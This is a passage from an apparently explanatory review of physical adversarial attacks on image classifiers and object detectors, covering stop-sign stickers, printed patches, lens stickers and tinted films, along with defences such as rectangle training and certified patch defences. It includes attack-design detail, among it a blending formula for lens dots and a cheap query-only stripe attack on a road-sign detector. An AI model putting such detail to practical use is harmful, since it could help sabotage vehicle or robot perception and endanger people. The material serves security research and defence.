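The trials were frames from a few short drives, though, and someone had cropped each image to the sign by hand before it was classified. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the published images and videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues reported no detection rates, only example frames and videos, and said the effect was too strong to need significance tests.

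They argued that close cropping had removed much of the difficulty. A distant sign looks much like a near one once both are cropped and resized to a standard square. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern can appear shifted or at a different size within the box. The classifiers' input was also only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions used at least 64 by 64.

Eykholt and colleagues had partly tested this by cropping the images at random while keeping most of the sign in view. One classifier then gave the intended label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For the other, the figures were 60% and 100%. So careful cropping helped the attack, but the stickers could fool a classifier without it. Nobody had designed them to fool a detector, which was a separate problem.

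In October 2017, Lu and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. Two months later, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had used large perturbations to make physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to detectors and confirmed that the earlier stickers had not been enough to fool them. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes another attack on Faster R-CNN but says people would probably notice the altered signs.

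Both sides were right about their own experiments. The attacks that failed in 2017 either did not account for the camera or targeted a different kind of model, so their failure was poor evidence about attacks designed for the task.

### What gets lost on the way

Colour accuracy is often the first thing lost between a digital attack and the camera's image of it. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in commercial 3D printing and had to allow for them when optimising their attack. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used a professional printer costing about $35,000 and found that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and photographs of the printed versions. This count includes even the smallest difference, which makes the change look larger than it was. When they photographed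 an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78% of pixels differed from one picture to the next.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain that when a patch is seen from further away or resized by software, its neighbouring colours mix together. This blurs sharp patterns and weakens the attack. This mixing can also happen after the photograph is taken, because many models shrink the image before analysing it.

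Lighting changes the colours again. Simple changes in brightness did little to weaken the attacks in the 2016 tests, but real light can also be uneven or tinted. The camera's image signal processor then removes noise and adjusts colour and contrast, and each manufacturer does this differently.

### Six cameras and one patch

*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the camera affects an attack's success. A person carried a patch meant to hide them from a version of the YOLO detector while the researchers photographed them with two ordinary cameras and four phones. The researchers took 20 photographs per patch with each device and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the person.

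AdvPatch, a 2019 patch, succeeded in 35% of photographs from the Canon camera and none from the iPhone. The choice of camera made little difference to the detection of people without patches. The 20 photographs came from only four sessions, so smaller differences between cameras may not be meaningful.

A newer patch, T-SEA, hid 44.5% of people when the researchers pasted it into image files. In the physical test, it failed completely on five cameras and succeeded in 5% of photographs on the sixth. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to how they scored detections. T-SEA tends to make the detector draw several boxes on one person, and they counted even a box around half the body as a detection.

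Their own patch takes the camera into account. They trained a network on simulated examples to imitate an image signal processor, and placed it between the patch and the detector during optimisation. The optimisation alternated between improving the patch and searching for camera settings that would make it fail. The resulting patch succeeded in 90–100% of photographs from every camera tested.

It had hidden only 54.4% of people in the digital test, but this doesn't show that printing improved it, because the digital test used 855 people in 288 varied pictures and the physical one used a single person carrying the patch. Comparing versions of the patch is more informative because the physical set-up was the same. Across the six cameras, the patch averaged 70.0% without a camera model, 68.3% with a camera model on random settings, and 95.8% with the search for the worst settings. So averaging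 over possible cameras added nothing here, and the benefit came from preparing for the least favourable one.

### Optimising in the physical world

Biton and colleagues measured the gap more directly by putting the same patches on the same objects, first in the image file and then as printed stickers. They used five objects, including a small car and a stop sign, half a metre from the camera. The detectors' average confidence in the correct object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. The printed patches therefore had a little under a quarter of the digital patches' effect. The patches came from two older attacks with default settings, so better designs might lose less of their effect.

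One solution is to leave out the digital stage. A projector shines a patch onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the computer updates the patch and projects it again. In one test, this cut YOLO's confidence in a stop sign to zero, whereas a printed patch computed digitally left it at 1.00. For a car, confidence was 0.16 with the projected patch and 0.96 with the printed one.

The comparison changes two things at once, because a projector, unlike a sticker, also adds light to the scene. The attack's success also depended on the set-up. The camera had two lenses, and when the researchers took the higher of the two scores, the detector's confidence score for the car rose from 0.16 to 0.59. In separate tests on a car, the median drop in confidence was under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, the detector couldn't find the car even without a patch,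 so the attack worked best where detection was already close to failing.

To handle changes of scale, Bagley and colleagues built patches from solid areas of colour, which survive resizing better than fine detail. During optimisation, their method repeatedly groups nearby pixels of similar colour and gives each group a single colour. They report that these patches outperformed earlier designs in both digital and physical tests. For the physical tests, they displayed the patches on screens attached to cardboard figures, which made distance and angle easy to control but left out the losses from printing.

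Some studies of physical attacks use no physical objects. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tests simulated stickers covering about 5% of the image, on the reasoning that errors and noise would make real ones less damaging. This is reasonable for a given sticker design, but an attacker could choose a different design that works better on camera than in the simulation.

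*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the 2016 set-up with a newer phone and perturbations of at most 16 out of 255. This time, the attack used the model's predictions on photographs of the printouts to decide how to change the image. In many cases, the model got every photographed image wrong, yet the same attacks did poorly as digital files. Software again straightened and cropped each photograph, so the experiment didn't test whether the faint patterns would survive a moving camera. A test on the files alone would have missed attacks that worked on paper, while the digital score for T-SEA greatly overstated how well that patch worked in front of a camera.

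## Do models that resist digital attacks also resist physical ones?

In tests, defences against small pixel changes have sometimes given partial protection against stickers and similar physical attacks, and sometimes none. The largest gains have come when developers trained the model on changes that resemble the physical attack.

### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested the two leading digital defences of the time, adversarial training with PGD and randomized smoothing, against two published physical attacks. One puts a pattern on eyeglass frames to make a face recognition network misidentify the wearer. The other, from Eykholt and colleagues, puts stickers on stop signs. Both attacks were white-box and untargeted.

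Wu and colleagues simulated the frames and stickers on digital images. Their attacker could set every pixel inside the frame or sticker exactly and didn't have to allow for changes in viewpoint, and so was stronger than someone with a printer. A defence that passes this test should usually work against the printed version too, and even one that fails might still stop a printed sticker.

The face network identified ten people with 98.9% accuracy on unaltered test images. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. The best adversarially trained version, with an L∞ budget of 8 out of 255, fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks and was below 70% even on unaltered faces. Smoothed networks fell below 20% accuracy even under fairly weak attacks, and often came close to zero.

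The stop sign test used 40 small images. Under the strongest attack, which optimised the stickers over 1,000 steps, the undefended network got 25% of the signs right, the best adversarially trained network 42.5%, and the best smoothed one 62.5%. Under a 10-step attack, the adversarially trained network got 57.5%. Digital robustness therefore partly carried over to the physical attack, though the gain from adversarial training under the strongest attack was only seven signs. Smoothing did worst on the glasses and best on the stickers, so a result on one kind of object does not reliably predict the result on another.

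### Was the training too hard or the wrong kind?

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Norm-bounded attacks might be too hard for networks to learn from, in which case the training would have failed to protect the networks even against those attacks. Or the training might have protected them against norm-bounded attacks but not against physical ones.

Curriculum training, which starts with a small attack budget and doubles it in stages, made the networks more resistant to the digital attacks used in training. Against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8, the undefended face network got every image wrong, while one with curriculum training got 73.6% right. On traffic signs, this training raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.8%, but the same sign network got only 42.5% of stop signs right under the strongest sticker attack.

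They concluded that training had used the wrong threat model. The evidence for this is good for the signs, even though the digital test used all kinds of traffic sign and the sticker test used only stop signs. It is weaker for the faces, because the digital tests covered only curriculum training, while the network that did best against the glasses had ordinary adversarial training.

The two explanations are also connected, because a developer couldn't have solved the problem by raising the budget. An L∞ budget large enough to cover stickers of any colour would be close to 255, but a budget of 128 already lets an attacker turn any photograph into a plain grey square, which leaves the network nothing to recognise. In practice, ordinary adversarial training made no progress even at a budget of 16.

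### Attacks the developer didn't train for

Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They tested Mądry and colleagues' network, which resisted L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit.

The attacker only had to keep the digit readable. In the first attack, the attacker left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged but could alter the rest of the background freely. This reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In the second, the attacker drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried again if the network still got the digit right. This attack requires no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts.

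These results don't contradict the network's digital score, which only covers changes of up to 0.3. The background changes were so large that a norm limit large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues didn't report how an undefended network would have performed, so the experiment shows that the training gave inadequate protection, but not that it had no effect.

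Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, more carefully measured the effect of training, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They tried six attacks that the developer of a norm-based defence wouldn't have trained for: pixel changes whose sum is limited (the L1 norm), elastic warping, changes to the data inside a JPEG file, and computer-generated fog, snow and striped noise. An optimiser chose the details of each attack, such as the shape of the fog.

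A network's score for an attack is its total accuracy across six attack strengths, divided by the total for networks trained against that attack and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means that the network was half as accurate as the networks trained against the attack. The last column averages this score over the six attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Score against the six unforeseen attacks |
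|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

In Kang and colleagues' tests, training with a small L∞ budget tripled the score against unforeseen attacks, so their statement that current defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks" seems too strong. But raising the budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points and lowered the unforeseen-attack score by almost 5. Choosing the network with the best L∞ score would therefore have meant less protection against other, unforeseen attacks.

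All six attacks were digital. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) later ranked defences on several kinds of attack at once, including elastic warping, JPEG changes and changes limited by a measure of visual difference.

Patches can also become more effective when something else degrades the image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes a test of ten ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images with adversarial patches, with and without added noise. Noise consistently made the patches more effective, although networks that compare all parts of an image with each other were more robust. Noise had stopped many attacks from working in Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 tests, but those attacks made only faint changes to the image. Noise probably weakens a bold patch less than it weakens a network's ability to recognize the real object.

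### Malware that still has to work

Some of the best evidence that norm-based training can stop real attacks comes from research on malware detection. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied detectors that look for malicious code in PDF files. A detector turns a file into a list of numbers, called features. In norm-based training, the simulated attacker changes these numbers directly and is penalized for large changes. The changed features might not correspond to any working PDF.

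The study's realizable attack, EvadeML, edits actual PDF files by inserting, deleting and swapping parts. It then runs each edited version in an isolated test environment to check that it still does harm. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious files that each detector still caught under this attack.

| Detector | No defence | Norm-based training | Training on EvadeML | Norm-based training with conserved features |
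|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2% | 100% | 96% | Not applicable |

How well norm-based training worked depended on how the detector represented a file. It stopped the attack completely for PDFRate, which uses features such as the file's size and how often certain keywords appear. It greatly helped the two detectors that use the file's structure, but they still let about a third of the files through.

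To close the gap, Tong and colleagues looked for "conserved features", which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, such as the path inside the file that leads to a malicious script. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved. Norm-based training worked much better when the simulated attacker had to leave these eight unchanged. The method needs yes-or-no features, so they couldn't apply it to the version of PDFRate in the table.

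Training on EvadeML prepared the detectors badly for other attacks, although it looks like the safest choice in the table. Most of these detectors caught none of the attacks from MalGAN, which adds features found in harmless files, while the detectors trained with conserved features caught all of them. MalGAN changed only the features, though Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could add the corresponding parts to a real PDF. A developer who trains on one real attack may therefore do worse than one who uses an abstract attack with a few realistic constraints.

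### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues made a similar compromise for images. Glasses and stickers have different shapes, but both cover part of the picture, and an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep that part small. The researchers therefore trained networks against an adversarial rectangle of fixed size that could appear anywhere in the image.

At each training step, the algorithm slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most. It then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 10 or 30 promising positions and tries only those.

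Against the strongest sticker attack, the rectangle-trained network classified 90.5% of stop signs correctly, compared with 62.5% for the best smoothed network. Its accuracy on unaltered traffic signs of all kinds was 92.5%, down from 98.7% without a defence. The faster version scored 84% against the stickers and 95.8% on unaltered signs. These results come from the best settings for each method, so they may be slightly too high. With other rectangle shapes and numbers of PGD steps, the slower version scored as low as 71% against the stickers, which was still better than smoothing.

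The training also protected against the glasses much better than the digital defences did, and it helped against triangles and hearts, shapes the network hadn't seen in training. Square patches on faces gave the clearest comparison. The table shows how often each network named the right person at each patch size, measured as a share of the image.

| Patch size | No defence | Curriculum adversarial training | Randomized smoothing | Rectangle training |
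|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 48% | 81% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 59% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 24% | 27% | 81% |
| 25% | 6% | 19% | 15% | 24% |

Adversarial training made the network considerably worse against small patches and somewhat better against large ones. Smoothing made no difference against patches covering 5% of the image but helped at 10%. These smoothing results are for a noise level of 0.5. Wu and colleagues used a level of 1 in their main comparison, and smoothing did worse at that level for most patch sizes. Rectangle training worked very well until the patches became much larger than the training rectangles, which covered about 10% of the image.

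The rectangle-trained face network in this table got 0% of images right against PGD with an L∞ budget of 8, the same as the undefended network. But it was far better at resisting patches, which a norm-bounded test would not have shown.

### Printed patches on car roofs

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a related defence against real printed patches. The attacker put a patch on a car's roof to hide the car from a detector that used pictures from a camera above a side street. The researchers had only 780 training images. They trained the detector without any attack, placing patches of random pixels on the cars and, for part of the training, painting everything except the cars black.

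Detectors usually report a car when their confidence that one is present reaches 0.5. On the same street, with a printed patch, average confidence was 0.38 for a detector with ordinary training and 0.75 for ARMOR. The attacker had designed this patch without knowing about the defence. In digital tests, patches designed against each detector lowered average confidence to 0.14 with ordinary training and 0.62 with ARMOR. The most effective attack tested reduced ARMOR's average to 0.48, just under the threshold. A detector can miss individual cars even when its average confidence is above 0.5.

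Random patches alone raised the 0.14 to only 0.25. Most of the improvement came from blacking out the background, which made the detector report many cars that weren't there until the researchers mixed ordinary pictures back in. ARMOR did less well on blurred pictures of moving toy cars. Its average confidence for cars without patches was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector, although it still did better than the ordinary detector when the cars had patches.

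This defence works because its training resembles the attack, so it isn't evidence that norm-based robustness transfers. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but found it very unstable on so little data and did not report the figures. Randomized smoothing did poorly even against harmless random patches, with an average confidence of 0.46.

Other developers train directly on adversarial patches. *IPG* (2025) reports high detection scores after such training, but it tested patches the detector had already seen. The malware results are a reason to be cautious about these scores, because an attacker can design a new patch.

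### Guarantees against any patch

A certified patch defence has a proof that no patch within a stated limit can lower the defence's performance on an image below a certain level. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains, the guarantee covers every position in a specified set and any pattern inside the patch, so more sophisticated attacks within the same limits can't break it.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchGuard, a defence that uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small area of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and PatchGuard combines the features in a way that limits the influence of the corrupted ones.

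Another approach, PatchCleanser, masks part of the image, has the network label the result, and repeats this with the mask in different places. The masks are large enough that at least one hides the whole patch. If the labels differ, the defence adds a second mask to decide which label to use. If the network labels an image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can change the final answer. PatchCleanser's developers, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), reported that it labelled 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and could guarantee the correct label on 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

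A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image contains about 1,000 pixels, whereas a smoothing certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 doesn't cover a complete change to even one pixel. The patch certificate is a far better model of an attacker with a sticker, but it gives no guarantee against faint changes spread over the whole image.

Developers normally check these proofs on unaltered test images with known labels, but a working camera may receive an unlabeled image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a way to certify images that already contain patches, and *CertMask* (2025) tries to improve the choice of masks.

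Most of this work concerns classifiers. Wang and colleagues note that few certified defences exist for object detectors, and that one of them, ObjectSeeker, fails against several patches or a single large one. They also find smoothing a detector impractical because it requires running the detector thousands of times per frame.

A patch certificate also applies only when most of the image is unaffected, so it doesn't cover a translucent sticker on the lens, even if the sticker changes each pixel only slightly.

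## How does a sticker on the lens fool a classifier?

A film over the lens can alter most of the image at once because all the light that reaches the sensor passes through it. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) asked whether an attacker with only contact access to the camera could make a classifier misread every object of a certain type without going near the objects. They printed small coloured dots on transparent film, placed it over a camera's lens and filmed a computer keyboard, a stop sign and a coffee mug. In about half of the video frames, the classifier gave a wrong label that they had chosen in advance, such as "guitar pick" for the stop sign.

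### Why a dot becomes a faint, blurred spot

A camera focused on a distant sign can't also focus on a dot stuck to its lens. The light that forms each pixel passes through the front glass as a cone roughly as wide as the aperture. The cones of neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely there, so a single dot blocks a little of the light from each of many cones.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to predict this effect because they expected dust on the cameras of the Mars rovers. In *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*, Willson, Maimone and colleagues (2005) calculate the share of light a pixel loses by dividing the area of the speck inside the pixel's cone by the cone's total area at the glass. Pixels whose cones contain the entire speck lose the most light, and those whose cones contain only part of it lose less, which gives the spot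 a soft edge.

If the dot is smaller than the cone, the aperture determines the spot's width, and the dot's area determines only its darkness. If the cone is 2 mm wide at the glass, a black dot 1 mm wide blocks at most a quarter of a pixel's light, a 0.5 mm dot about 6%, and a 0.25 mm dot about 1.6%. All three leave spots of about the same width.

Willson and colleagues tested their model by scattering particles of roughly these three sizes on a window in front of a lens and photographing a white target. The spots were all about the same size but had three levels of darkness. Opening the aperture from f/22 to f/11, which doubles its width, widened the spots from 90–102 pixels to 191–203. The model had predicted 98 and 195. The particles varied too much in size for the test to check the predicted darkness.

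Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they printed smaller dots, which only made the spots more transparent. An attacker therefore can't draw fine detail on a lens or reproduce the faint pixel-by-pixel patterns of the standard benchmark.

A dot also adds light to the image. *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2009) showed that dirt on a lens dims the light from the scene and scatters light from elsewhere towards the sensor. Both effects are blurred, but the scene's edges and textures stay sharp because the dirt multiplies each pixel by a number that changes only gradually across the image. This helps the attacker, since a person looking at the picture still sees an ordinary keyboard with faint discoloration.

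### One sticker for every view

The sticker moves with the camera, so its spots stay at the same pixels while the object moves around the image. A digital attacker can compute a new change for each photograph and put it where the network is most sensitive, but the same sticker has to work whether the keyboard is near or far, straight or tilted, on the left or on the right. This makes it a universal perturbation, though only for one class of object.

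Let π(x; θ) be the image x as seen through a sticker with settings θ, such as the positions and colours of its dots. As before, f is the network, L the loss and y the correct label. If t is the label the attacker wants, the attacker's problem is

> maximise Σ [ L(f(π(x; θ)), y) − L(f(π(x; θ)), t) ] over θ

where the sum runs over many images of the same class. The first term pushes the network away from the correct label, and the second pulls it towards the attacker's label.

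A sticker gives an attacker far fewer choices than a digital attack does. An attacker who picks a row, a column and a colour for each of six dots makes 18 choices, while a digital attacker can set all 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

A sticker on the lens affects only that camera, but it can make the classifier misclassify every sign the camera captures. A sticker on a road sign can affect any passing car whose model is vulnerable to it.

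### The blending formula

Li and colleagues represent a dot as a blend of the original image and a single colour:

> new pixel = (1 − a) × old pixel + a × dot colour
>
> a = a_max · exp(−d^b)

Here a is the dot's opacity at that pixel, a_max is its opacity at the centre, and d is the pixel's squared distance from the centre divided by r², where r sets the dot's size in pixels. A larger exponent b gives a flatter centre and a steeper edge, but the opacity at distance r is always a_max/e, or about 37% of a_max.

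One example is a red dot with a_max = 0.3, b = 1 and r = 40 pixels on a mid-grey background, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Distance from centre | Opacity a | Red value (originally 0.50) | Change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.30 | 0.65 | 38 |
| 40 pixels | 0.11 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 80 pixels | under 0.01 | 0.50 | under 1 |

The green and blue values fall by as much as the red value rises. At the centre, the change is 38 levels, nearly five times the common benchmark limit of 8. It stays above 8 out to about 50 pixels from the centre, covering roughly 16% of a 224 by 224 image. The L2 norm of the whole dot is about 13, or 26 times the radius of 0.5 in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet certificate.

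So this dot leaves the scene perfectly readable but lies far outside both the usual training budget and that certificate. The sticker also can't produce most of the changes that the benchmark allows. A digital robustness score and a sticker test therefore measure a network's accuracy on almost entirely different images.

To add several dots, the computer applies the formula once for each, using each result as the old pixel in the next step. Where the centres of two such dots coincide, 49% of the original pixel value remains.

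The blending formula simplifies the optics by giving each dot a fixed colour. In the model of Gu and colleagues, the amount of stray light depends on how bright the surroundings are, including light from outside the picture, so settings that match a dot in an office may be wrong in sunlight or at night.

### Measuring the dots before searching for an attack

The formula can also describe dots that nobody can make, such as a small, vivid and nearly opaque one. An unrestricted search over the formula's settings could select such dots, and its success rate would then not measure what a real attacker could achieve.

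Li and colleagues therefore began by printing dots on transparent film and photographing the same scene with and without them. They adjusted their formula for simulating dots until the simulated dots matched the photographed ones. They learned from this how large and opaque a real dot would look, and which colours they could produce. They then searched for an attack using dots they knew they could print. They worked on one dot at a time, trying different positions and colours and keeping whichever did best across the images of the class.

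The important step is to fit the threat model to physical measurements before computing the attack. Eykholt and colleagues had already penalised unprintable colours in their stop sign stickers, but Li and colleagues measured the whole effect of a printed dot on the camera's image, including the dot's blur and transparency.

A round dot is simple enough to describe with a formula, while changes in weather or lighting are much harder. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replaced the formula with a neural network that learns from pairs of images, one normal and one altered. The network g takes an image x and a list of numbers z, and returns an altered image. The set of allowed changes is then

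> S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This keeps the norm limit but applies it to the settings z, so a small change in z could alter the lighting of a whole room. Wong and Kolter wanted the set to contain a close match for every real altered image, and such images to be likely in random draws from the set. They proved that the type of network they used meets both conditions if it trains well enough. They cited the camera sticker as a real-world attack but tested their method on other changes, including rotated digits, common image corruptions and different lighting.

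The first condition is mainly useful to a defender, who needs to account for everything an attacker might do. Even a set containing every possible image would satisfy it. Someone demonstrating an attack needs to show the reverse, that an attacker can actually produce the changes in the set. A set that includes dots that can't be printed doesn't meet this requirement.

Realistic limits don't always weaken an attack. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs to fool models that analyse aerial images. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than requested. They then ran the same search twice, once with the printer's measured colours and once with an evenly spaced set of digital colours.

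The researchers subtracted the success rate of an ordinary design of the same size from the attack's success rate, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of sticking anything on a roof. In simulation, using the printer's measured colours clearly raised this net success rate for three of six models that outline vehicles, by 12 percentage points in one case, but lowered it for several other models. None of the printed decals worked in a test on die-cast vehicles, though the test was too small to rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1%. Measuring the printer's colours made the simulation more realistic but did not guarantee that the attack would work on camera.

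### Results on video

Li and colleagues had full knowledge of the network they attacked, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier. Each printed sticker had six dots. The counts below come from the group's slides at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, and each row is a trial of 1,000 frames.

| Object (correct label) | Attacker's label | Frames with correct label | Frames with attacker's label | Frames with another wrong label |
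|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Stop sign ("street sign") | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Stop sign ("street sign") | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

On average, the network gave the attacker's label in 52.5% of frames, the correct label in 26.7%, and some other wrong label in the remaining 20.7%.

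The paper's abstract gives a different figure, a targeted success rate of 49.6%, which matches a digital test in which Li and colleagues simulated stickers with ten dots. That rate is close to the average for the printed stickers, but this doesn't show that the attack was just as effective when printed, because the tests used different numbers of dots. The digital test also used stored images, while the test of printed stickers used videos of three objects.

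Li and colleagues also don't report how often the network was right on the same scenes without a sticker, or with the same number of dots in random positions. Some of the errors might have happened anyway, especially in the keyboard trials. A keyboard has a space bar and often has a mouse next to it, so a network could plausibly give either label without any attack. An ordinary error is a much less likely explanation for the network labeling a stop sign as a guitar pick in 605 frames, so that trial is the best evidence that the choice of dots mattered.

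The video frames aren't independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Treating them as 1,000 separate tests would suggest a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for each trial. But the experiment is closer to five tests on three objects, and the success rate ranged from 42.7% to 60.5%.

### Random dots and newer models

In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) made one of the missing comparisons for a similar attack. They simulated a sticker that imitates raindrops on a lens by blurring and distorting small parts of the image. Their search tried many positions for the drops, focusing on the areas that mattered most to the network's decision. One random arrangement lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, while the arrangement found by the search lowered it by 60.

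Ordinary dust can also be harmless, at least to other kinds of vision software. Willson and colleagues simulated up to 2,000 fine dust particles on the cameras that the Mars rovers used to judge distance, and the software lost at most 3% of its distance measurements. Dust later settled on the real cameras without noticeably affecting these measurements. But the rover software compared two images and discarded unreliable matches, a safeguard that a single classifier lacks.

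The raindrop results also varied widely by object. With 40 drops, the VGG-19 network correctly labelled only 4% of images of Walker hounds but 60% of images of parrots. Guesmi and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, many of which look alike. The 2019 trial used three objects, so it could easily have overstated or understated how well lens stickers work in general.

*AdvRain* isn't a full replication, because its drops added no colour, its attacks were untargeted, and its main tests used VGG-19 and ResNet-34, which are no newer than the ResNet-50. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* calls the original sticker a notable example of its kind. Other researchers have designed new lens stickers. The one in *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) hid 42.27% of stop signs from object detectors. But nobody appears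 to have published a direct repeat of the 2019 experiment on a recent model.

The closest test on newer models may be *TAPDreamer* (2026), which attacks robots controlled by world action models. These models use camera images to predict how a scene will develop and to choose the robot's actions. The attacker replaces a small area of the camera image with a patch that stays in the same place, much like a mark on a lens. The same patch is meant to work across tasks and models.

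This attack edits pixels directly, and a dot on a lens couldn't reproduce a patch with sharp edges and fine detail. It is still relevant to stickers because the attacker needs only a publicly released visual encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numbers, and a few demonstration images from one task. Li and colleagues, by contrast, assumed full knowledge of the classifier, which an outsider would rarely have. If many robots and cameras use the same public encoder, an attacker might not need to know the rest of the model.

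### Is this a physical risk?

Li and colleagues conclude that their results show a physical risk when an attacker can access a camera. They did show that the attack is physically possible, which many studies of physical attacks do not. They tested printed dots with a real lens and sensor, and the network often made the specific error they wanted.

The size of the risk depends on things they didn't test, including how precisely the attacker has to place the film. In the dust experiments at f/22, the spots were about 98 pixels wide and the cone of light was about 1.1 mm wide at the glass. Sliding the film sideways by 1 mm would have moved every spot by almost its own width. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) criticises the 2019 sticker and its successor for relying on several small dots, which made them complicated to apply and prone to error. It uses a single translucent patch instead. An attacker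 could also make the search allow for small shifts, as Athalye and colleagues did for changes in viewpoint, but this would probably weaken the attack.

The attacker also needs to know how the camera will render the dots. They could learn much of this by buying the same camera and privately measuring the spots the dots make in its images. But if the camera's aperture changes with the light, the spots will change too. Doubling the width of the aperture makes a small dot's spot twice as wide and a quarter as dark.

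Covering the lens would be much easier, but the sticker leaves a normal-looking picture and lets the attacker choose the classifier's error. Li and colleagues describe the sticker's blurs as "very inconspicuous", but an attacker would need both whoever maintains the camera and any software that checks for a dirty lens to miss them.

The majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues suggested wouldn't necessarily correct the errors. In all five sticker trials, the attacker's label was the most common answer, so a vote over the whole video would have returned it every time. A vehicle would have to decide from a much shorter stretch of video, and the totals don't show whether the errors were spread evenly or clustered at certain distances and angles. The classifier wasn't connected to a vehicle, so the trials can't show whether the wrong labels would have affected driving.

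## What else can be done to a camera from outside?

Li and colleagues' sticker made a classifier give wrong labels, but a car also has to find objects and judge how far away they are. Other researchers have used contact access to hide signs from detectors and change the distances software estimates. An attacker with signal access can try similar things without touching the camera.

### Tinted films that hide signs

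Zolfi and colleagues hid stop signs from detectors with a lens film that carried eight translucent patches. Designing it required full knowledge of the detector. *Adversarial Camera Patch* replaces the patches with a single stripe of tinted film that crosses the whole view. A search program tries different positions, widths, colours and opacities in simulation. It uses only the labels and confidence scores that the detector returns, so the attacker needs to be able to query a detector but doesn't need to know its internal details. The stripe takes about half an hour to make, compared with about two hours for the older films. The equipment costs under $7, and the attacker can leave once the film is on the lens.

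The simulated attacks targeted a version of YOLO trained on Chinese road signs. A stripe covering 10% of the image's width hid the sign or changed its label in 40% of cases at an opacity of 0.1, and in 94% at 0.3. But the search found a separate stripe for each image, and a film on a lens can't change between frames.

The search succeeded after an average of 1.23 attempts when the stripe covered 90% of the width at an opacity of 0.9, so almost any film like this would have worked. That is closer to covering the lens than to a carefully designed attack. The narrow stripe with an opacity of 0.3 took about 82 attempts, which suggests that its exact design mattered much more.

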